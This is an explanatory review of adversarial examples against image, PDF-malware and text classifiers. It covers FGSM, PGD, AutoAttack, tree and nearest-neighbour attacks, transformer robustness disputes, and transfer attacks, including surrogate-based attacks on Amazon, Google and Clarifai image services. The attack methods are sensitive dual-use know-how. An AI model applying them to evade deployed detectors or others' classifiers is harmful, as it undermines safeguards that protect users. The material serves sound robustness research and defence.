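# Adversarial vulnerability across classifier types, and adversarial training as a defence

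## What is an adversarial example, and how is one made?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or e-mails into spam and legitimate mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, without changing its true class. The best-known case is from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the result a gibbon. Researchers have found the same weakness in classifiers of very different designs. Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns.

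### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set, has 28 × 28 pixels and so 784 numbers. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes such as "ship" and "frog", has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to between 0 and 1.

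In mathematical terms the classifier is a function $g$ that takes the list $x$ and returns one score for each class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. To train it, one needs a measure of how wrong it is, the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which first turns the scores into probabilities and then penalises a low probability for the correct class $y$:

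$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, which measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The same procedure also gives the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has one number for every pixel value. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss increases.

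The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another, and the margin is the distance from an input to that surface. For a linear classifier with two classes, which classifies by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, the boundary is flat and the margin is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$ in straight-line distance. A deep network has a curved boundary in thousands of dimensions, and no such formula exists for its margin. Much of the work on attacks consists of searching for a nearby point on the wrong side of the boundary.

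### Budgets and threat models

"Slightly" needs a number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an input $x$ that the classifier gets right, with class $y$. A changed input $x'$ is then an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

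The first condition requires the classifier to misclassify $x'$. The second keeps $x'$ within the perturbation budget, a ball of radius ε around the original, and the third keeps every pixel value valid. The formula does not guarantee that the change preserves the true class, so researchers have to ensure this by choosing a small enough ε.

The subscript $p$ marks the norm, the way of measuring a change. The two most common are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255, or about 1.6%. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker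 can spread this evenly over all 3,072 values, moving each by little more than two steps, or use it all to move one value by half the range.

The appropriate budget depends on the data set. On MNIST, Croce and Hein test with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, nearly ten times 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a similar budget, 0.25, on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper and that people can easily read the altered digits.

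The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know and may change. An attack can be untargeted, succeeding with any wrong answer, or targeted, succeeding only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong class. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks.

### How the phenomenon came to light

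People were deliberately evading spam filters and virus detectors long before deep learning. Early studies of evasion covered linear classifiers and a few closely related types. Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in 2013 and posted it online in 2017. The paper gave a gradient method for evading any classifier whose scores change smoothly with the input. They tested the method on support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary to leave a wide margin) and on small neural networks.

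Their main test was detecting malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it, so the method could only raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine almost every time.

Biggio and colleagues also distinguished two levels of attacker knowledge, a distinction still used in the field. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks this access, so they train a substitute model (the surrogate), create adversarial examples that fool it, and use them on the target. Their transfer attacks did nearly as well as their white-box attacks, even with a surrogate trained on only 100 sample files labelled by querying the target. An attacker can also use a surrogate when the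 target has no usable gradient, as with decision trees.

In the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks for images and introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a chosen wrong class $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

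where $f$ gives the classifier's answer and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The length of the best $r$ is the distance from the image to the region of class $l$, and the smallest such distance over all wrong classes is the margin. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they settled for an approximate one from a general-purpose optimiser. Against AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the day, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps. The examples they printed, whatever they had shown before, all came out as "ostrich".

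The effect of a change to an image depends heavily on its direction. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks.

### One step: FGSM

The optimiser was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

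$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and keeps only its sign, which gives the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then moves each value by ε in that direction and clips any result outside the valid range to the nearest valid value.

Under an ℓ∞ constraint, it is right to keep only the sign of each gradient entry and discard its size. A small change $\eta$ to $x$ raises the loss by roughly $\eta \cdot \nabla_x L$, a sum with one term for each pixel value. The constraint limits each entry of $\eta$ separately, so each term is largest when its entry has size ε and the same sign as the gradient there, however small that gradient is. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Under an ℓ2 constraint,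 the best step would be along the gradient itself.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of digits, whereas networks of that kind normally misclassify about 1%. FGSM uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step, and that gradient may be a poor guide if the loss surface is curved. It also changes the input by the full ε even when a smaller change would be enough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation.

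### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget and takes a small FGSM step of size α. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original and to the valid range. The attack computes a new gradient at that point and repeats. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, ε is 8 and α is 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient changes sign, later steps can lower the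 value again, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

PGD could still get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final loss values were close together, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much better maxima, so they trained networks against PGD, choosing parameters to minimise the loss under perturbations chosen to maximise it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

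### Measuring robustness: AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget; clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered inputs. An ideal measure of robustness would count the inputs for which no permitted change causes an error, but computing this exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size. An attack gives only an upper bound on that count, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes a classifier look safer than it is.

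Gradient attacks often failed because the gradient was too close to zero to give them a direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues had already noticed that their neural networks seemed to resist attack largely for this reason at many inputs. Croce and Hein traced a similar failure in PGD to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the probability $p_y$ it assigns to the correct class is so near 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the network's answers. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.67%, while Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

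That set is AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method in a targeted form, with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the scores and no gradients.

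AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight, and one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network fell by only three points, which is evidence that PGD is a strong attack on networks that do not hide their gradients.

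*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the test into a public leaderboard. Each entry gives the model's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed budget, any lower robust accuracy achieved by another attack, the network architecture and whether training used extra data. The organisers leave out models that randomise their answers, have zero gradients or run an optimisation while classifying, because standard attacks cannot reliably measure their robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that it lists only robust models, so readers cannot see how accurate a comparable network would have been after standard training, which uses only unaltered inputs.

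### Does "imperceptible" belong in the definition?

The formal definition of an adversarial perturbation does not require it to be imperceptible, although many accounts describe it that way. A norm is only a rough measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change individual pixel values enormously, although hardly anyone would see a difference, while a faint texture well inside an ℓ∞ budget may stand out against a clear sky. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

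Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether adversarial examples also affect people, using 38 participants. They made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ limit of 32 steps, large enough to be noticeable. Participants saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the experimenters flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but destroyed its effect on networks.

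Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down controls. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants had to choose between dog and cat for an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image.

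In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control (95% confidence interval). Their estimate probably comes from the same data, since the participant numbers match exactly, so it should not count as a replication. They also found slightly more errors on attacked images when viewers had unlimited time (13.5% against 8.9%), and concede that large perturbations may cause part of the effect by covering up telling details.

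Their later experiments avoid that problem. In each, close to 400 people saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit and with changes of only 2 to 16 steps. In the most convincing design, one version was perturbed towards, for example, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, they chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

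Other studies of human agreement with networks reach different conclusions. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to a range of images, including television static and collages of features. Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement is weak, varies greatly between people and images, and falls to near chance once the experimenter controls the choice of images and answers. They suspect that people make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. That objection is weaker against the cat-and-truck design, where people chose differently between the same two images depending on the question.

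So the effect on people is real but small. With a change of 2 steps, participants in that design chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network not used to make the perturbations.

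## Which kinds of classifier are vulnerable?

Researchers have attacked all the common kinds of classifier directly, and none has proved immune. The kinds differ in how much an input must change to fool them and in how hard that change is to find. Surviving the standard attacks doesn't show that a classifier can be fooled only by large changes, because a different attack may find a small one that works.

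### Linear models and support vector machines

A linear classifier is the simplest target. Its gradient is the weight vector $w$ at every input, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the best change. In the PDF experiment, where an attacker could only add keywords, the best move was always to add the keyword that counted most strongly towards "legitimate" until it reached a cap of 100. In most cases this was /Linearized, which appears mainly in harmless files. The five to ten additions that got a malicious file past the linear support vector machine were therefore usually copies of a single keyword. Biggio and colleagues had set each detector to flag at most 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake. Adjusting the support vector machine's main training parameter made no difference.

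A support vector machine can also have a curved boundary. The usual version, with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples, which falls off quickly with distance. In the PDF test, it was harder to evade than the linear machine, but attacks on it still succeeded.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether a certain pixel's brightness is below 0.4, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds a number. Practical systems add up the numbers from many trees and classify by the sign of the total. The total changes only when an input value crosses a threshold. Everywhere else the gradient is zero, so it gives FGSM and PGD no direction in which to change the input.

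Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, did without the gradient. They rewrote the search for the smallest successful change as a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which good commercial solvers exist. The program has a variable for every threshold test (1 if the test holds, 0 if not) and one for every leaf, and it imposes three kinds of constraint:

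- tests on the same pixel must agree, since a value below 0.3 is also below 0.5;
- exactly one leaf in each tree is active, and every test on the path to it must come out the right way;
- the active leaves must add up to a total with the wrong sign.

The solver minimises the distance from the original image subject to these constraints, and the minimum is the exact margin. Flipping a test only requires moving the pixel just past the threshold, which may be a very small change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats the method as the strongest white-box attack on trees, because if the solver reports that no solution exists, there is no adversarial example.

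The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently, but the solver worked on ordinary trained models. Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote a faster, approximate attack that changes one pixel at a time. Each step makes the change that moves the total furthest towards the wrong class, and the attack stops when the classifier's answer changes.

They then compared seven classifiers on telling handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They took 100 test images that all seven got right and looked for the smallest change that fooled each classifier, measured in four norms. The tree ensembles were the easiest to fool in all four, even easier than the linear models. The RBF support vector machine appeared hardest to fool. Accuracy on clean images does not explain the ranking. The boosted trees, the neural network and the RBF machine all had a test error of 0.25%, the random forest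 had 0.20%, and the linear models had 1.5%.

The top of that ranking is less certain than the bottom. The solver found the smallest possible changes for the trees and linear models, but Kantchelian and colleagues had to use gradient and greedy searches for the neural network and the RBF machine, and these searches may have missed smaller changes.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and has no training phase in the usual sense. It gives a new input the label of the closest example (1-NN) or takes a vote among the closest few. Its output is a step function, so it has no useful gradient.

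Early attacks on 1-NN moved an image in a straight line towards a training example of another class until the label changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed that the nearest point on the boundary need not lie on any such line, and that the attack can overstate the margin by an arbitrarily large factor. Their own method is exact. Let $z$ be the image, and let $x_j$ be a training example of a wrong class. The smallest change that brings $z$ closer to $x_j$ than to any example of the correct class solves

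$$\min_\delta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z+\delta-x_j\|_2^2 \le \|z+\delta-x_i\|_2^2 \ \text{ for every } x_i \text{ of the correct class.}$$

The term $\|z+\delta\|_2^2$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves constraints that are linear in δ. The attacker solves the problem once for each wrong-class example and keeps the smallest δ. This takes polynomial time, whereas the same task is NP-hard for tree ensembles and ordinary neural networks. The attacker can rule out most of the subproblems without solving them.

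Even against this optimal attack, 1-NN had a lower robust error than a convolutional network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (2024) reports that 1-NN also had higher average accuracy under attack than TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training, on 135 two-class problems drawn from those two sets and CIFAR-10. But choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among ten, and comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise objects in colour photographs. A classifier can have wide margins around the images it gets right and still get too few right to be useful.

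### Why a missing gradient gives no protection

A classifier can have a small gradient at an image even when its decision boundary is close. For example, a tree ensemble's score is flat around an image even if a split threshold is only one hundredth of the pixel range away, so a failed gradient attack on a tree ensemble is not evidence of robustness.

The same flatness had stalled the plain gradient attack on neural networks in the PDF test. Biggio and colleagues got around it by adding a second term to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

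$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the detector's score for "malicious", the $x_i$ are $n$ known legitimate files, and $k$ is a bump-shaped function that is largest when $x$ is close to $x_i$. The bumps have width $h$, and λ sets the term's weight. The sum still has a slope where $g$ is flat, and this slope moves the file towards regions where legitimate files are common and the score is likely to be low. The attack evaded the neural networks far more often with this term. The term only slowed the attack on the linear machine, whose gradient was already adequate.

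Square Attack and attacks through a surrogate also need no gradient from the target.

### Networks for photographs

Most of the evidence on adversarial examples comes from studies of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and use self-attention to combine information from all patches at once.

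Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked both kinds, along with Big Transfer (BiT) models. BiT models are large convolutional networks pretrained on a much bigger image collection and then tuned to the task. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet, about four times the usual 4/255. Each attack used 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly. The last column below gives results for the self-adjusting form of PGD included in AutoAttack.

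| Model | Data set | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Self-adjusting PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164 (convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 (pretrained convolutional) | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 (convolutional) | ImageNet | 77.0% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16, 512-pixel input (transformer) | ImageNet | 85.4% | 29.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
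| BiT-M-R152x4 (pretrained convolutional) | ImageNet | 85.3% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the study's main results, attacks reduced accuracy to zero for all 15 combinations of model and data set. The larger BiT model still classified 85.2% of its CIFAR-10 images correctly after an attack with one gradient step, but none after an attack with many steps.

Pretraining on a larger dataset did not help either. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, at a perturbation budget of 0.001, was 8.1%, compared with 13.2% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone.

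### The dispute over transformers

Several early papers nevertheless concluded that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. As late as 2023, *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (Li, Domico and colleagues) treated this as established for white-box attacks, citing six papers.

The claim rests on budgets far smaller than those in the table above. At a budget of 0.001, Shao and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 48.1% for a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16. At 0.003, robust accuracy was 6.0% for ViT-S/16 and 0.2% for the ResNet-50, and at 0.01 it was zero for both. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 steps, so saving the image as an ordinary file would round the perturbation away. Results at this scale are useful for comparing margins but provide little evidence about security.

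Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of pattern each network relies on. They filtered PGD perturbations to keep only fine detail or only coarse structure. Against fine-detail perturbations with a budget of 0.01, the transformer ViT-B/16 kept 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 3.3%. Against coarse perturbations, the ResNet-50 did slightly better, with 59.0% to the transformer's 55.8%. Putting convolutional layers in front of ViT-B/16 raised its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack, with a budget of 0.001, from 39.8% to 27.7%.

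Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons were unfair. They often set a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters against a transformer with 86 million, and the two had gone through different training. Bai and colleagues matched the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 passes over ImageNet. Most of the gap disappeared:

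| Model | Measured by | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Shao and colleagues | 77.6% | 48.1% |
| DeiT-S, distilled version | Shao and colleagues | 79.3% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Shao and colleagues | 77.6% | 13.2% |
| DeiT-S | Bai and colleagues | 76.8% | 22.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Bai and colleagues | 76.9% | 17.8% |

At 4/255, both of the models that Bai and colleagues trained fell to zero.

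Even in this comparison, DeiT-S had its own optimiser and strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), which the ResNet-50 lacked. A second experiment tested the effect of augmentation, using an attack that could paste up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, compared with 19.7% for the ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, and its accuracy rose to 49.1%. Adding another augmentation method raised it to 52.4%. Both results were higher than that of DeiT-S.

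After adversarial training at 4/255, a gap opened again, with accuracy under AutoAttack at 35.5% for DeiT-S and 26.4% for the ResNet-50. The gap closed completely when Bai and colleagues changed the ResNet's activation function, the non-linear operation that each unit applies to its input. They replaced the usual ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth alternative that transformers use. They count the activation function as part of the transformer's training recipe, though it is a small part of the architecture.

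In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that a single shared training recipe may suit one architecture better than another, so they used publicly available models, each tuned by its own designers. This is a reasonable way to find out which downloadable model is more robust, but a weaker way to find out whether self-attention is the reason, and their own figures suggest that training matters a great deal. At 0.001, ViT-B/16 had a robust accuracy of 39.8% when pretrained on a larger image collection and 59.8% when trained from scratch with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. The two DeiT-S results above differ by about as much, although one of those models also learned from a convolutional "teacher" and the two groups used different numbers of test images.

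Bai and colleagues' explanation of the causes is therefore better supported. Transformers may still have some advantage at very small budgets, but a change of training recipe can outweigh it. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that extra attention blocks improved resistance to transfer attacks but not to white-box attacks.

### A comparison of 144 models

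In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (January 2026), Hoak, Li and McDaniel ran AutoAttack on 144 ImageNet models. Most were convolutional, and the rest included transformers and hybrids of the two. The perturbation budgets were a quarter of a step, half a step and one full step out of 255. They kept the budgets this low so that robust accuracy would differ between models instead of falling to zero for all of them. At the smallest budget, it ranged from almost zero to about 60%.

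They mainly asked whether models that process images more as people do are harder to fool. They scored each model on 105 tests, some comparing it with recordings from the visual brain or with human choices, others measuring its accuracy on distorted images. Average scores were poor predictors of robust accuracy. At the smallest budget, average similarity to human behaviour accounted for only 6% of the variation in robust accuracy, and at one full step none of the averages had a statistically significant relationship with it. Some individual tests predicted it much better, notably those that measure whether a model classifies by shape or by texture.

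Hoak and colleagues mapped the models by their scores on all the tests and found that the robust ones formed a tight cluster while the fragile ones were widely scattered. They conclude that models can be fragile in many ways but that robust models share a particular profile of scores. However, some of the 144 models had undergone adversarial training, and the cluster may simply consist largely of those. The study does not report architectures separately either, so it cannot settle the dispute over transformers.

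Hoak and colleagues had to drop all seven VOne models, which begin with a simulation of the brain's primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on the models' altered or masked gradients. They suspect that earlier work, which presented VOne models as more robust than ordinary networks, overestimated their robustness.

### Text

The weakness extends beyond images, to text classifiers as well as PDF detectors. An attacker cannot change a word by 3% of its range, so attacks on text replace words or characters, and the budget limits how many. Mahmood and colleagues describe earlier attacks on BERT, a pretrained transformer for language. One group altered sentences while keeping their meaning, to test BERT at judging sentiment and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Another used BERT's attention scores to find word patterns that would mislead it.

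Shao and colleagues report that, in studies of text, transformers have usually resisted adversarial attacks better than older network types. They caution that swapping words is very different from adding a faint pattern to a picture, so these results are weak evidence about vision.

### Which classifiers resist best, and what they give up

The RBF support vector machine and 1-NN do well on small, simple images, but neither is competitive on large photographs. The RBF machine sacrificed no accuracy in separating 2s from 6s.

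The ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation was the most robust of the networks with standard training that Shao and colleagues tested. Its clean accuracy was 76.7%, seven points below the version with convolutional layers in front but one point above the ordinary ViT-B/16, so it was more robust than the ordinary model without being less accurate. This advantage disappeared as the perturbation budget grew, and at 0.01 its robust accuracy was 0.1%.

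In these comparisons, only adversarially trained networks kept much of their accuracy at the usual ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 with GELU classified 35.5% of images correctly under AutoAttack, while the standard network classified none correctly. On unperturbed images, its accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 76.9% for the standard network.

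## Do perturbations made for one classifier fool others?

Perturbations made for one classifier often fool others, but the success rate depends on the size of the perturbation and on how closely the surrogate (the attacker's own model) resembles the target. Published success rates for transfer attacks range from under 1% to nearly 100%. Some of the high rates overstate the effect, because every target makes some errors on unaltered inputs and a large enough change in any direction will cause more. A transfer rate is therefore most informative when reported with the target's accuracy on unaltered inputs and its error rate under random noise of the same size as the perturbation.

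### Different networks and different training data

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST with six small models: three linear classifiers, two networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input). For each model they made perturbations just large enough to fool it on every training image, then gave the altered images to the other five.

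Adversarial examples made for the larger of the two hidden-layer networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network, so these modest rates reflect real transfer. In the same experiment, one linear classifier misclassified 21% to 25% of the networks' adversarial examples, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

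To test whether transfer depends on shared training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. The smallest perturbations that fooled the network they were made for, with a root mean square change of about 0.06 per pixel, fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.1% to 8.2% of the time, while random noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%.

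They then scaled the same perturbations up to a strength of 0.1 without changing their direction. Transfer rose to between 22% and 50% across the halves, and reached 96% and 98% between the two networks that shared a half. Random noise of that strength still caused less than 3% error. Direction therefore matters far more than size. Size still has an effect because a minimal perturbation stops just past the surrogate's boundary, and a target whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly.

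The training sample has little effect on a linear model's adversarial examples, because the model's weights determine the best attack and different samples produce similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, shows the weights of two logistic regressions (linear classifiers that output probabilities) trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s, and the weights look alike.

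### From one learning method to another

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to five learning methods: neural networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. They first trained five models by each method on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits and measured transfer between models of the same kind. With perturbations of at most 0.3 in ℓ∞ norm, FGSM examples made for one model fooled the others more than 94% of the time for logistic regression and at least 49% of the time for neural networks. Examples transferred less often between support vector machines, between decision trees and between nearest-neighbour models.

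To test transfer between methods, they trained one model of each kind on 50,000 digits and lowered the FGSM budget to 0.25. Of the examples made for logistic regression, the support vector machine misclassified 91.43% and the decision tree 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on which model they were made for. Combining all five models in a vote helped only partly, as the vote was still wrong on up to 44.14% of the examples.

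The attack on the decision tree had no setting for perturbation size, and its perturbations were on average about one eleventh as large as the others, so examples made for the tree were much less likely to fool other classifiers. This may well explain the network's 0.82%. The high rates for the tree as a target are also hard to interpret, because very small changes can fool trees and Papernot and colleagues did not compare their attacks with random noise. Moving most pixels by a quarter of their range in almost any direction might make a tree misclassify an image.

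The same paper describes attacks on image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Papernot and colleagues sent each service 800 queries, trained a logistic regression on the answers as a surrogate, and used it to make adversarial examples. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of these examples and Google's 88.94%. A surrogate trained on the target's answers has an advantage over one trained independently because it learns to copy the target's decision boundary. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* points out that an attacker can then improve the success rate through effort, whereas an attacker with an independent surrogate relies partly on luck.

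### Large photographs and targeted attacks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five convolutional networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Their untargeted attack ran an optimiser for 100 steps against one network. The other networks each misclassified between 61% and 95% of the altered images.

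However, the perturbations were large, with a root mean square size of about 23 of the 255 steps, whereas the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 permits at most 4. Perturbations smaller than 2 steps fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. Gaussian noise was much less effective than the attacks, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

Targeted attacks almost never transferred. When an image was optimised to make one network give it a chosen wrong label, another network gave it that label at most 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues improved on this by optimising each image against four networks and testing it on a fifth. With perturbations of about 30 steps, the fifth network gave the chosen label to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50) of the images. In the untargeted version, perturbations of about 17 steps reduced the fifth network's accuracy to at most 6%.

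Liu and colleagues also tried the images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. Of the targeted images made on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the photograph, and 2% received labels close to the attacker's choice. For images made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers had to judge by eye which labels counted as close.

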